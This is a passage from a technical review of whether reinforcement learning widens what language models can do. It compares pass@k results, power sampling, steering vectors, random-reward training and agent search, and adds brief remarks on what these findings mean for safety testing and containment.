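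Most of the 48 gains were outside mathematics, as ProRL's developers would have predicted, but so were most of the losses. The other seven trained models, one of them an earlier version of ProRL, also lost more questions than they gained. Some of the differences were small, such as that for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model that gained 16 questions and lost 23, which could easily be chance.

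These counts leave out the puzzles on which much of ProRL's case rests. Wu and colleagues tested those separately:

| Puzzle | Base model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Most attempts | Base model, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, hard set | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
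| BoxNet (planning how to move boxes) | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

Whether a base model appears unable to solve a task can depend heavily on the number of attempts it gets. On the dice puzzles, the base model solved none within four attempts, about half within 1,024 and all within 8,192. In leg counting, where the model calculates the total number of legs in a group of animals, ProRL reached 30% with two attempts and made no further progress in the next thousand. On BoxNet, ProRL kept a clear lead over the base model even at 16,384 attempts.

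Formatting contributed to some of the apparent gains. ProRL had trained on puzzles from the same collection and usually wrote its answers in the form the checker required. The base model often used other notation for a fraction or put spaces between the letters of a palindrome. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted equivalent notation, so their results measure the difference in problem-solving more fairly than results from a strict checker would.

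Since RL's ideal optimum cannot lower pass@k, these losses must come from how training is done in practice. Wu and colleagues also found that training on the same problems need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, by imitating solutions and with the RL algorithm DAPO. On Minerva, the imitation-trained model scored 36% with one attempt, compared with 41% for the RL-trained model. With 256 attempts, it reached 67%, compared with 63% for the base model and 55% for the RL-trained model.

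### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also improve its score by finishing more of its answers. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens, and an answer that hits the token limit counts as wrong even if the reasoning was going well. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) separated this effect from the others. It compared 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, each with a base model that could already write long reasoning. Both models in a pair answered every physics and mathematics problem eight times.

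Yang divides the change in single-attempt success into three parts. *Finishing* is the gain from completing more answers within the token limit. *Reliability* is the gain from being right more often once an answer is complete. *Reach* covers problems where the base model finished all eight answers and got every one wrong. A model can do this by chance on a problem it is able to solve, so Yang subtracts the base model's score on problems where the trained model did the same.

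Suppose there are 100 problems, and the base model leaves 20 unsolved. On the other 80, it finishes 50% of its answers and gets 80% of the finished ones right. After RL, the model finishes 75% and gets 90% of those right. It also succeeds in 10% of attempts at the 20 problems the base model left unsolved, which adds 2 points to its overall score. The base model earns 1 point on problems that the trained model leaves unsolved.

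| Part of the gain | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing | 80 × (0.75 − 0.50) × 0.90 | 18 |
| Reliability | 80 × 0.50 × (0.90 − 0.80) + 1 | 5 |
| Reach | 20 × 0.10 − 1 | 1 |

The percentage point subtracted from reach is added to reliability, so the parts add up to the full 24-point gain, from 32% to 56%. Only one of those 24 points counts as reach, even though the success rate rose by three-quarters.

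In Yang's results, finishing made up 82% of the combined change in finishing and reliability at the tight limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Yang then gave the base models 64,000 tokens on the problems where RL had helped at those limits. On the problems chosen at 4,000 tokens, the base models' success rose from 44% to 80%, above the trained models' 68% at the tight limit. On those chosen at 8,000, it rose from 38% to 59%, slightly below the trained models' 65%.

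For 16 of the 20 models, the limit used in training was long enough for the base model to finish nearly every answer. At that limit, these models' physics scores rose by an average of 3.2 points through reliability and only 0.2 through finishing. Across all 20 models, reach averaged 0.3 points on physics and never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets.

To find out why the trained model was more reliable, Yang took 40 problems that the base model solved in one to four of eight attempts and the trained model solved more often. For each problem, Claude, a language model from Anthropic, compared a right solution with a wrong one and looked for the step that made the difference. On 12 problems, the two solutions differed only in the form of the answer or in how the checker had marked it. Claude identified 26 decisive steps in the other solutions, all of which also appeared in the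 base model's samples. The base model had often written the step in a wrong solution too, but had not carried it through.

### Problems that only the trained model solved

The best candidates for a new ability are physics problems that the trained model solved and the base model got wrong in all eight completed attempts. Yang checked 144 of these cases and found only five real differences in physics. The first 121 cases came from comparisons at a limit of 16,000 tokens. With 56 more attempts, the base models solved 87 of them. Yang then drew new answers from both models for the remaining 34. The trained model's advantage disappeared on 22, the models differed only in the form of their answers on nine, and three were real differences. The other 23 cases came from comparisons at the models' own training limits. Yang read these without drawing more samples and found the other two real differences.

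ProRL accounted for two of the five, even though most of the other models had trained on little or no physics. Its result also depends heavily on Yang's definition of reach. If a base model gets a problem wrong seven times and runs out of tokens once, the problem does not count as unsolved, and any gain on it counts as finishing or reliability rather than reach. If such problems counted as unsolved, ProRL's reach would be as high as 6.7 points at its training limit of 8,000 tokens. The base models in ProRL's group (those that often ran out of tokens at the training limit) solved 44% of such problems with 64,000 tokens, so only part of that extra reach comes from the token limit.

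The main set of physics problems also limited how much reach a model could show, because Yang had kept only problems that another model could sometimes solve. On a harder set of 671 problems without this filter, reach still did not exceed 1.8 points. The two highest figures came from QuestA, whose training prompts included part of a solution, and KnowRL, which added hints to most of its prompts. Yang read the 19 clearest cases on that set in which one of these two models solved a problem that its base model had not, and 13 held up. Outside help during training may therefore extend a model's reach a little, but both models also trained on the same problems, which could be the real cause.

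### Strategies that RL favours or drops

RL can raise a model's coverage on some tasks and lower it on others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train two models on 48,000 mathematics problems: Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, and Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been fine-tuned. After training, both usually did better on mathematics with one attempt but worse with 1,024. On BoxNet, however, the Qwen model rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024, although its RL had included only mathematics. The Gemma model also gained coverage on BoxNet, but its single-attempt score fell.

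When the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, its change in coverage on CodeContests, a programming benchmark, reversed direction. They conclude that the effect on coverage depends on the base model, the training problems and the test, and that large gains tend to occur where the base model seldom succeeds. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that RL extends a model most when it trains on problems at the edge of its competence, though here the gain came without any training on the task itself.

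Cheng and colleagues compared 16 solutions from the Qwen base model with 16 from the trained model on each of 240 questions. They used a language model to describe the strategy behind each solution, such as algebra or exhaustive search, and group similar ones. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the trained model. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in any of the 16 base solutions to the same question. On one programming question, for example, all 16 base solutions compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used a faster binary search.

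The 12.7% is weak evidence of new strategies because 16 samples can easily miss strategies the base model already uses. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of its 16 solutions will contain it. If the base model were sampled again, some of the solutions would also use strategies absent from the first 16. Only the amount by which 12.7% exceeds the share of such solutions could be evidence of new strategies.

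Cheng and colleagues explain the changes with a simplified model that first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. RL favours strategies that work on the training problems, and it also comes to favour them on other problems with similar internal features. As the KL penalty becomes very weak, the trained model keeps only the strategies that training favours most for a given problem, and chooses among them in the same proportions as the base model did.

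Suppose a puzzle can be solved only with strategy C, and the base model uses strategy A in 80% of its samples, B in 18% and C in 2%. If training removes A and leaves the ratio of B to C unchanged, the model uses C in 10% of samples (2/20). If training removes C instead, the model can no longer solve the puzzle. Training can therefore increase or reduce coverage without adding a new strategy.

This explanation assumes a fixed list of strategies, so no new ones can appear. It can account for higher coverage without new strategies, but it does not rule out that some were created.

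### Where the alternatives disappear

A model that no longer solves a problem in a certain way may have lost the ability, or it may still have it but never start that way. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, distinguished these possibilities using Countdown puzzles. A program can list every valid solution, so the researchers knew which ones a model had missed. They grouped the solutions by the first number and operation, such as "4 ×".

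In their main run, they trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older RL algorithm that GRPO simplifies. Between steps 50 and 275, the success rate with one attempt rose from 5% to 28.5%, while the share of all valid solutions that appeared in 320 samples fell from 34% to 11%. The base model rarely wrote an answer in the right format and found only 10% of the solutions, so the drop was a loss relative to an early stage of RL, not to the base model. With 256 attempts per puzzle, the model at step 275 solved 38.5% of the puzzles, more than the base model's 22.8% but less than the 59.6% it had solved at step 50.

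The loss occurred mostly at the start of a solution. Zhou and Li found that the later model's log-probability for valid solutions was lower than an early checkpoint's by 4.5 nats per token up to the first operation and by 0.28 nats per token after it. When they gave the model at step 275 only the opening of a chosen kind of solution, such as "Let me try: 4 *", its success rate with that kind rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. With the same help, the step-50 model's success rate was 11.3%. RL had therefore made the model better at completing these solutions but much less likely to begin them.

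In 28 cases, a way of starting a solution that had appeared at step 50 was absent from all 320 samples at step 275. When the researchers supplied that opening, the step-275 model completed a valid solution of that kind 53% of the time. Sampling alone would have suggested that the ability was gone. A safety test that relied only on sampling could also miss a dangerous skill that a few words in the prompt would bring back.

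Countdown solutions are short, so success depends mostly on a good start. On longer mathematics problems, Zhou and Li also found the largest changes before the first calculation, but later mistakes mattered more.

### Training that keeps or widens coverage

Narrowing does not always happen. Zhou and Li examined three successive versions of OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers trained it first to imitate solutions, then to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finally with RLVR. Over these stages, single-attempt success across six mathematics benchmarks rose from 45% to 61%, and coverage at 64 attempts rose from 78% to 83%. The variety of first calculations changed little. In the Countdown run, the researchers also recovered some of the lost solutions by blending the later layers of the step-275 model with those from step 50. This raised the share of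 valid solutions found from 11% to 15% without reducing single-attempt success.

Another way to preserve alternatives is to stop rewarding successful answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces NOPO, a method for tasks where a check can prove an answer wrong but cannot prove it right. For instance, a program that fails a public test contains a mistake, but one that passes may still fail on other inputs. Before RL, between 20% and 67% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong, depending on the model and benchmark, and ordinary RL would reward all of these wrong programs.

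NOPO only makes failed answers less likely. The push on an answer weakens once its probability falls below what the reference model gives it, and the method skips any group of samples in which every answer failed. The training therefore never singles out one successful answer to copy, and the probability it removes from failures can spread over everything else. Across five programming, logic and mathematics benchmarks, the average share of problems solved within 16 attempts was:

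| Model | Before RL | After GRPO | After NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.9% | 48.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.9% | 48.3% | 52.1% |

These gains make the models more useful, but 16 attempts are too few to show that NOPO extends what they can do. In many of Yue and colleagues' comparisons, the trained model was still ahead of its base model at 16 attempts.

### Lucky answers and uneven comparisons

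Repeated sampling can also favour base models unfairly. RL makes a model's final answers less varied, so when neither model can work out the answer to a question, the base model's guesses cover a wider range and are more likely to include the right one. Wu and colleagues found that the entropy of final answers in mathematics fell from 1.30 nats in ProRL's base model to 0.66 nats in ProRL, which is roughly equivalent to a drop from 3.7 equally common answers per question to 1.9.

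The risk varies by task. In the family puzzles, the answer is a single word such as "aunt". If there were 20 possible words, random guessing would find the right one within 64 attempts 96% of the time, so the base model's 100% at 1,024 attempts is little evidence of its reasoning ability. About a quarter of the losses outside mathematics for ProRL's first version came from a test of factual knowledge, where repeated attempts can also be repeated guesses. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues in which checking the reasoning as well as the final answer changed the comparison between base and trained models.

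Lucky guesses probably do not explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in programming, where passing a full set of tests by chance is very hard. They also read solutions to hard problems and found sound ones for most of the problems they checked, but they checked only a few dozen. Xu and colleagues' results also show that the strength of the programming evidence depends on the quality of the tests.

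Chance also affects which questions appear to be gained or lost. A model that solves a question once in 2,000 attempts on average has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 2,048 attempts, so two separate tests of that model would disagree about the question 46% of the time. Chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so the balance between them is more informative than either number alone. ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses are far too uneven to be due to chance. Even so, a question counted as lost after 8,192 failures could have a success rate as high as one in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

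Models that make the same number of attempts don't necessarily use the same amount of computation either. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ProRL's mathematics answers averaged about 6,500 tokens and its base model's about 10,400, so ProRL could make about 1.6 attempts with the tokens its base model used for one. For DAPO-Qwen-32B, RL instead lengthened the average answer from about 1,400 tokens to 5,000, so the base model could make about 3.5 attempts with the tokens the RL model used for one.

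Contamination (test problems or their solutions appearing in the training data) could make a base model seem better at reasoning than it is. A solution the model recalls once in 500 attempts counts the same as one it works out. The 2024 AIME was public before Qwen2.5 came out, and Yang did not compare the test problems with the models' training data. But some of Yang's competition problems were newer than every model in the study, and reach was small on that set too.

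### What counts as the base model

All 20 of Yang's comparisons, and most of Wu and colleagues', start from models that had already learned long reasoning, often by imitating a stronger model. Such imitation widens the range of problems a model can solve, so RL had less left to add. Yang's finding that RL rarely widens this range therefore applies to the last stage of training. The full path from a purely pretrained model could still have widened it a great deal.

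Yue and colleagues' mathematics comparisons start from purely pretrained models, as does Cheng and colleagues' work with Qwen3, but the RL runs were short. Yue's longest was 450 steps, and Cheng's main experiments used 200. A long run from a purely pretrained model, with thousands of samples per question before and after, would be a better test of ProRL's claim. None of these studies includes a model with more than 32 billion parameters. In Yang's data, four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters had more reach than any smaller model, but part of this came from the checker, which was more likely to reject a larger model's correct answers because of their form. It is therefore still unclear whether RL adds more at larger scale.

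For containment, the relevant base model is the one the developer trusts. A developer who has tested only the purely pretrained model can't rely on the final model staying close to a later, distilled model, because distillation may already have added a dangerous ability.

### Whether one success in a thousand is a capability

Much of the disagreement is about whether a model that rarely solves a problem counts as able to solve it. Yue and colleagues say it does if the model succeeds within a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. By that standard, RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. A user who asks a question only once would say that the base model cannot solve a problem it rarely gets right.

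The two standards differ most when nobody can recognise the right answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a model 1,000 times and keep the one program that passes, so a success rate of 0.1% is useful if the runs don't take too much computation. Someone who asks for medical advice has no such test and couldn't pick out the right answer from 999 wrong ones. In practice, the base model then lacks the ability, and RL provides it.

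The same reasoning applies to harmful abilities. An attacker can often tell whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, so a base model's rare successes may already be dangerous if failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker. But if each failure could alert the defenders, or if the attack needs several rare steps in a row, a base model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts poses much less risk than a trained model that nearly always succeeds. Becoming more reliable can therefore make a model much more dangerous, even if its coverage stays the same or shrinks.

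## Measurements inside models and tests without reward learning

If RL mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, a simpler intervention on the base model might achieve much the same result. Researchers have tried changing how they sample from the model, adjusting its internal activity and rewarding it at random. Others have examined how RL changes a model's weights, and how far it moves a model from the base model when there is no penalty for doing so.

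### Sampling likelier answers from an untrained model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got better answers from existing models using only the models' own probabilities. Their method, *power sampling*, aims to draw each whole answer with probability proportional to pᵅ, where p is its original probability. They used α = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This target distribution is the exponential tilt with the answer's log-probability as the reward and β = 1/3.

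Lowering the sampling temperature also favours likely text, but it works one token at a time. Suppose a model begins with A 40% of the time and can then finish in only one way. It begins with B the other 60% of the time, followed by one of two equally likely endings, so each of those answers has a probability of 30%. At the temperature that corresponds to α = 4, the model would begin with A only about 16% of the time. Exact power sampling would begin with A 61% of the time, because A leads to the most likely answer. Power sampling can help when a likely first step has only unlikely continuations.

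Calculating pᵅ for every possible answer is infeasible, so the software approximates the distribution by repeated rewriting, without ever checking whether the answer is correct. It writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps the old or the new version using a rule that favours the likelier one. After ten such attempts, it adds the next block.

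Karan and Du compared the results with GRPO training on mathematics problems:

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming (HumanEval) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
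| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, mathematics | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the RL training had not included. But sampling at a low temperature alone gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about two-thirds of GRPO's gain on mathematics. GRPO barely improved Phi's mathematics and made its programming worse, so power sampling's large lead over GRPO on Phi is weak evidence of what RL can do when it works well.

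The method generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers averaging 679 tokens. Its total grows with the square of the answer's length, so at the same settings a 6,500-token answer would take about 85 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version that is 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by rewriting mainly where the model is uncertain.

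A later test on harder problems was much less favourable to power sampling. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained three models with GRPO and measured how much of the gain power sampling could recover. It recovered only 18 to 27% of the gain on MATH500. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, it did no better overall than greedy decoding. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it scored about 10% and 14% on the two contests, while the RL model scored 23% on both. Power sampling raised the share of contest answers that never reached a conclusion from 12% to 22%.

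Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured the gain over sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already captures some of the benefit of favouring likely text. Their RL may also have changed the model more. It doubled the average answer length on the contest problems to about 6,500 tokens, whereas Karan and Du's GRPO lengthened answers on MATH500 only from 600 to 671 tokens.

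Power sampling also favours likely answers whether or not they are right. With α = 4, a right answer that was half as likely as a wrong one becomes a sixteenth as likely as the wrong one, whereas a reward could reverse the order. Good results from power sampling are therefore evidence that the model already assigns higher probability to sound answers on those problems, but not that a reward is unnecessary on problems where its most likely answers are wrong.

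### A few hundred decisions per answer

Zhang, Lu and colleagues recovered far more of the gain by using the RL model to choose about 4% of the tokens in the base model's output. At each step, both models predicted the next token from the text so far. If their most probable tokens matched, the base model sampled as usual, and if not, the software inserted the RL model's choice. Across 120 AIME problems, this raised the base model's success rate from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%.

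The first word borrowed from the RL model was always "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with this word and then letting it write the rest itself recovered 35% of the gain. Copying other habits of the RL model hurt performance. The RL model wrote "Wait" almost six times per answer, but forcing the base model to write it at set points cut its success rate to 4.5%. The benefit seems to depend on stopping to check at the right moment and on many subtler changes in wording.

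The combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% means the RL model made roughly 250 choices in each. Those choices can carry a lot of information that the base model lacks, and each one also changes the text that the base model continues from. The experiment therefore shows where the two models differ, but not that the base model could have made the same choices alone. The KL divergence can also be large even when few tokens change.

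With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, the RL model 61.4%, and the base model 61.6%. The lead over the base model could be chance, but chance would not easily explain the lead over the RL model. It is therefore possible to keep the RL model's useful choices without losing as much variety as it did.

### Steering the base model from inside

At each layer, a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Adding another list, called a *steering vector*, to the activations can make a particular behaviour more likely without changing the model's weights. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) used such vectors to make base models imitate reasoning models.

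They compared nine reasoning models with their base models. For each reasoning model, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that finds recurring patterns in activations, to sort the sentences in the model's answers into 5 to 15 kinds of step. They then trained one vector per kind to make the base model more likely to continue as the reasoning model would. In the final test, the base model generated the answers while the reasoning model processed the same text. Whenever the two models' top predictions for the next token differed, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

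For four models trained with RL, steering the base model recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between it and the reasoning model, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. The steering was applied to only about 5 to 12% of tokens. For four models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, it recovered 11% of the gap. In two of the RL pairs, choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20 and 28%, and steering in random directions made the base model worse. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation also teaches new steps.

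In the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, steering recovered about 90% of the gap on grade-school problems but only 49 to 60% on the two harder sets, a difference that is lost in the average. The true gap may also be larger than measured, because answers were limited to 2,048 tokens. In Yang's tests, the 7-billion-parameter RL model from this group finished only 65% of its answers within about 2,000 tokens, compared with 98% for its base model. The limit must have had a smaller effect on Venhoff and colleagues' problems, where that model scored between 88% and 93%.

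The reasoning model also supplied the timing, which may be the difficult part. A base model that can check a calculation when prompted, but never does so at the right moment, may fail a problem no matter how many attempts it is realistically given. Learning the timing would then count as creation under Li and Liu's definition. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their low recovery for the imitation-trained models could be due to poor vectors rather than new steps.

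A steering vector can improve accuracy largely by changing the first word of a response. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights and used RL to train only steering vectors. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap to full training on six mathematics benchmarks. Its main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word. Adding "To" to the prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. The same kind of vector had a much weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

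*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that a better score after steering does not prove that a vector represents reasoning. In its small test on Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, amplifying three supposed reasoning features either left the AIME score unchanged or lowered it.

### Rewards that carry no information

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a known wrong one added 24.1. Llama and OLMo models usually gained little or got worse with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers.

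One cause was the Qwen model's habit of writing Python code in its answers, though it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code above 90%. Making the original model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, but the same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by about 22 points.

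Random rewards favour no answer on average, so Shao and colleagues attribute the training's direction to GRPO's clipping rule. If a token's probability may rise by at most 20% in an update, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. Clipping can therefore favour the model's common habits over its rare ones. In their experiments without clipping, the results varied by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees, finding that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the answers are.

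Qwen may also have seen the test problems in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this by giving models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of problems and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards push the model towards recalling stored answers. In keeping with this, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards clearly outperformed the others on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models. The other rewards changed AIME scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

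A low starting score can also exaggerate the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat format sharply reduced the accuracy of Qwen base models, so RL may have partly taught them to cope with the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticised several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, for reporting starting scores below official or standardised results.

Contamination cannot explain everything, because random rewards sometimes help on new problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generated arithmetic word problems and tested successive versions of OLMo 2 7B saved during its original training. In the early versions, even correct rewards barely helped. In versions from later in pretraining, correct rewards worked but random ones had little effect. In versions saved after the developers switched to a curated mix with more task-focused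 data, some runs with random rewards also made large gains.

To separate the effect of the model from that of the answers it trained on, Mao and colleagues trained two versions, from just before and just after this switch, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. On answers written by the earlier version, that version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. Luck mattered a great deal, since one of the later version's 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80%, but so did what the model had learned before RL. The effect also depends on more than model family, since *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task and not on the others.

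These experiments show that a model can make a large benchmark gain without learning anything from its rewards. A model may still learn more from correct rewards. In Shao and colleagues' runs with correct rewards, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at solving problems in ordinary language.

Mao and colleagues also used correct rewards to train two versions of OLMo that both started at 3.5% accuracy. The best run reached 8.5% from one version and 55% from the other. A developer who measured only the starting accuracy would have missed this difference, and could miss a similar one in a dangerous skill.

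### Small changes to the weights

RL's useful effect on the weights can have a simple form, which may also make RL seem limited. A layer's weights form a large table of numbers, and training adds another table, the update, to it. An update is *sparse* if it changes only a few entries. It is *low-rank* if it is the sum of a few patterns, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. An update made of a single pattern, called rank-1, can still change every entry.

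*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that the largest such pattern in each layer gives nearly all of RL's improvement in reasoning. The researchers trained models on Countdown puzzles and, every ten steps, discarded everything but this pattern. The models earned much lower rewards in training than under ordinary GRPO, but did only slightly worse on test puzzles.

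Ye and colleagues took four released models trained with RLVR, kept only the largest pattern in each layer's update, and discarded the rest. Scores on a safety benchmark fell by about 4 points in all four, and scores on a test of general knowledge fell by about 3. Two models can therefore be similar at mathematics and still differ in safety. In a fifth model, whose training had also included imitation, the safety score rose from 45% to 66%, so the direction of the effect depends on how the model was trained.

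The change is also larger than "rank-1" suggests. The largest pattern makes up only a small part of the update's total size, and the researchers had to scale it up to match the size of the full update. Scaling it up may have caused some of the damage to other skills.

A simple internal change can also have wide effects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) takes the difference in activations between a base model and a version fine-tuned on a narrow task. Adding this difference to the base model causes misbehaviour well outside that task. Limiting the size or complexity of an internal change would therefore be a poor substitute for limiting KL divergence, which at least measures the change in outputs.

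### Why learning from its own answers keeps a model close

Models trained with RL tend to stay fairly close to their base model, even without a KL penalty, a tendency that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal call RL's Razor. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning, Fast and Slow* that on-policy RL, in which a model learns from its own current answers, is biased towards solutions with the least KL divergence from the starting model.

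Suppose a base model solves a problem with method A in 9% of attempts and method B in 1%, and otherwise fails. In the ideal case, RL removes the failures and keeps the ratio between the methods, so the model uses A 90% of the time and B 10%. Its divergence from the base model is then ln 10, or 2.3 nats, the minimum for a model that always succeeds. A model that learns by imitating a teacher who always uses B is equally accurate, but its divergence from the base model is 4.6 nats.

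This is a preference among solutions and doesn't limit how far the model can move from the base model. If every solution is rare in the base model, even the closest one is far away. In practice, RL also often narrows the range of methods the model uses instead of preserving their relative frequencies.

Tiwari and colleagues' experiments show that on-policy RL can still change a model substantially. They trained a model on mathematics and then started a new round of RL on checking factual claims. Its accuracy on the second task fell to almost zero within 40 steps and stayed there, whereas a model without the mathematics training learned the task.

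Alternating RL with a search for better prompts gave better results, so that the prompts held part of what the system had learned. This method reached the same reward with up to 70% less divergence from the base model, and the resulting models learned the second task much better. For containment, however, the lower divergence could be misleading, because it measures how far training moved the model but not what the new prompts changed. To measure the whole change, a developer would have to compare the trained model with its new prompts against the original model without them.

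## Observations of agents, search and discovery

An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly, for example by searching documents or running code, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Everything it reads becomes part of its prompt, so feedback can change its behaviour even if its weights stay fixed. Comparing an agent with its base model is therefore harder than comparing two models that each write a single answer.

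### Likely steps and unlikely paths

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats a single answer as a one-step interaction. In longer interactions, later outcomes depend on earlier decisions. As in the algebra experiments, every step can be likely under the base model even though the whole path is very unlikely, and training that makes each step more reliable can make that path common.

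The divergence adds up over the model's own steps, as it does over the tokens of a single answer. The environment's responses add nothing, because the environment responds to the same actions in the same way whichever model takes them.

Multiplying the probabilities of individual steps can also make a task look harder than it is. An agent that sees an error message can correct its mistake, so one bad step need not ruin the attempt. Tools can also supply missing information. A model would guess a random eight-digit reference number about once in 100 million attempts, but it can easily copy the number from a document it retrieves. A model with tools may therefore reach an answer through likely actions, even if it would almost never produce that answer without them.

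### More attempts and more searches

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) varied the number of attempts, k, and the number of rounds of tool use allowed in each attempt, T. Their measure, pass@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds within T rounds. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may have to look up who directed the film before it can search for that person. More attempts may not be enough if each allows only one search.

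The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, on 200 questions that require searching a small set of passages. One version learned through GRPO with a KL penalty, and another learned by imitating one expert search per question. They then gave each model 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five searches per attempt where the tool was available. Out of 100 questions of each kind, the models solved:

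| Type of question | Base model | After RL | After imitation | Gained and lost through RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 84 | 89 | 3 and 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 | 5 and 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 | 5 and 1 |

On the dependent searches, the RL model did slightly worse than the base model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) and did better only with more attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the base model overtaking the RL model as attempts increased. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do.

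However, the evidence for an expansion is weak. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. A checkpoint saved 150 steps before the end of training solved 78 of the questions, only one more than the base model. Failing all 64 attempts at a question rules out only success rates above about 4.6%, at 95% confidence.

The difference between RL and imitation is harder to attribute to chance, since the RL model solved nine of the ten dependent questions that only one of the two models solved. But the imitation model was trained on expert searches that followed a fixed template, and it tried about 15 different sequences of searches per question, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 after RL. More varied demonstrations might have worked better.

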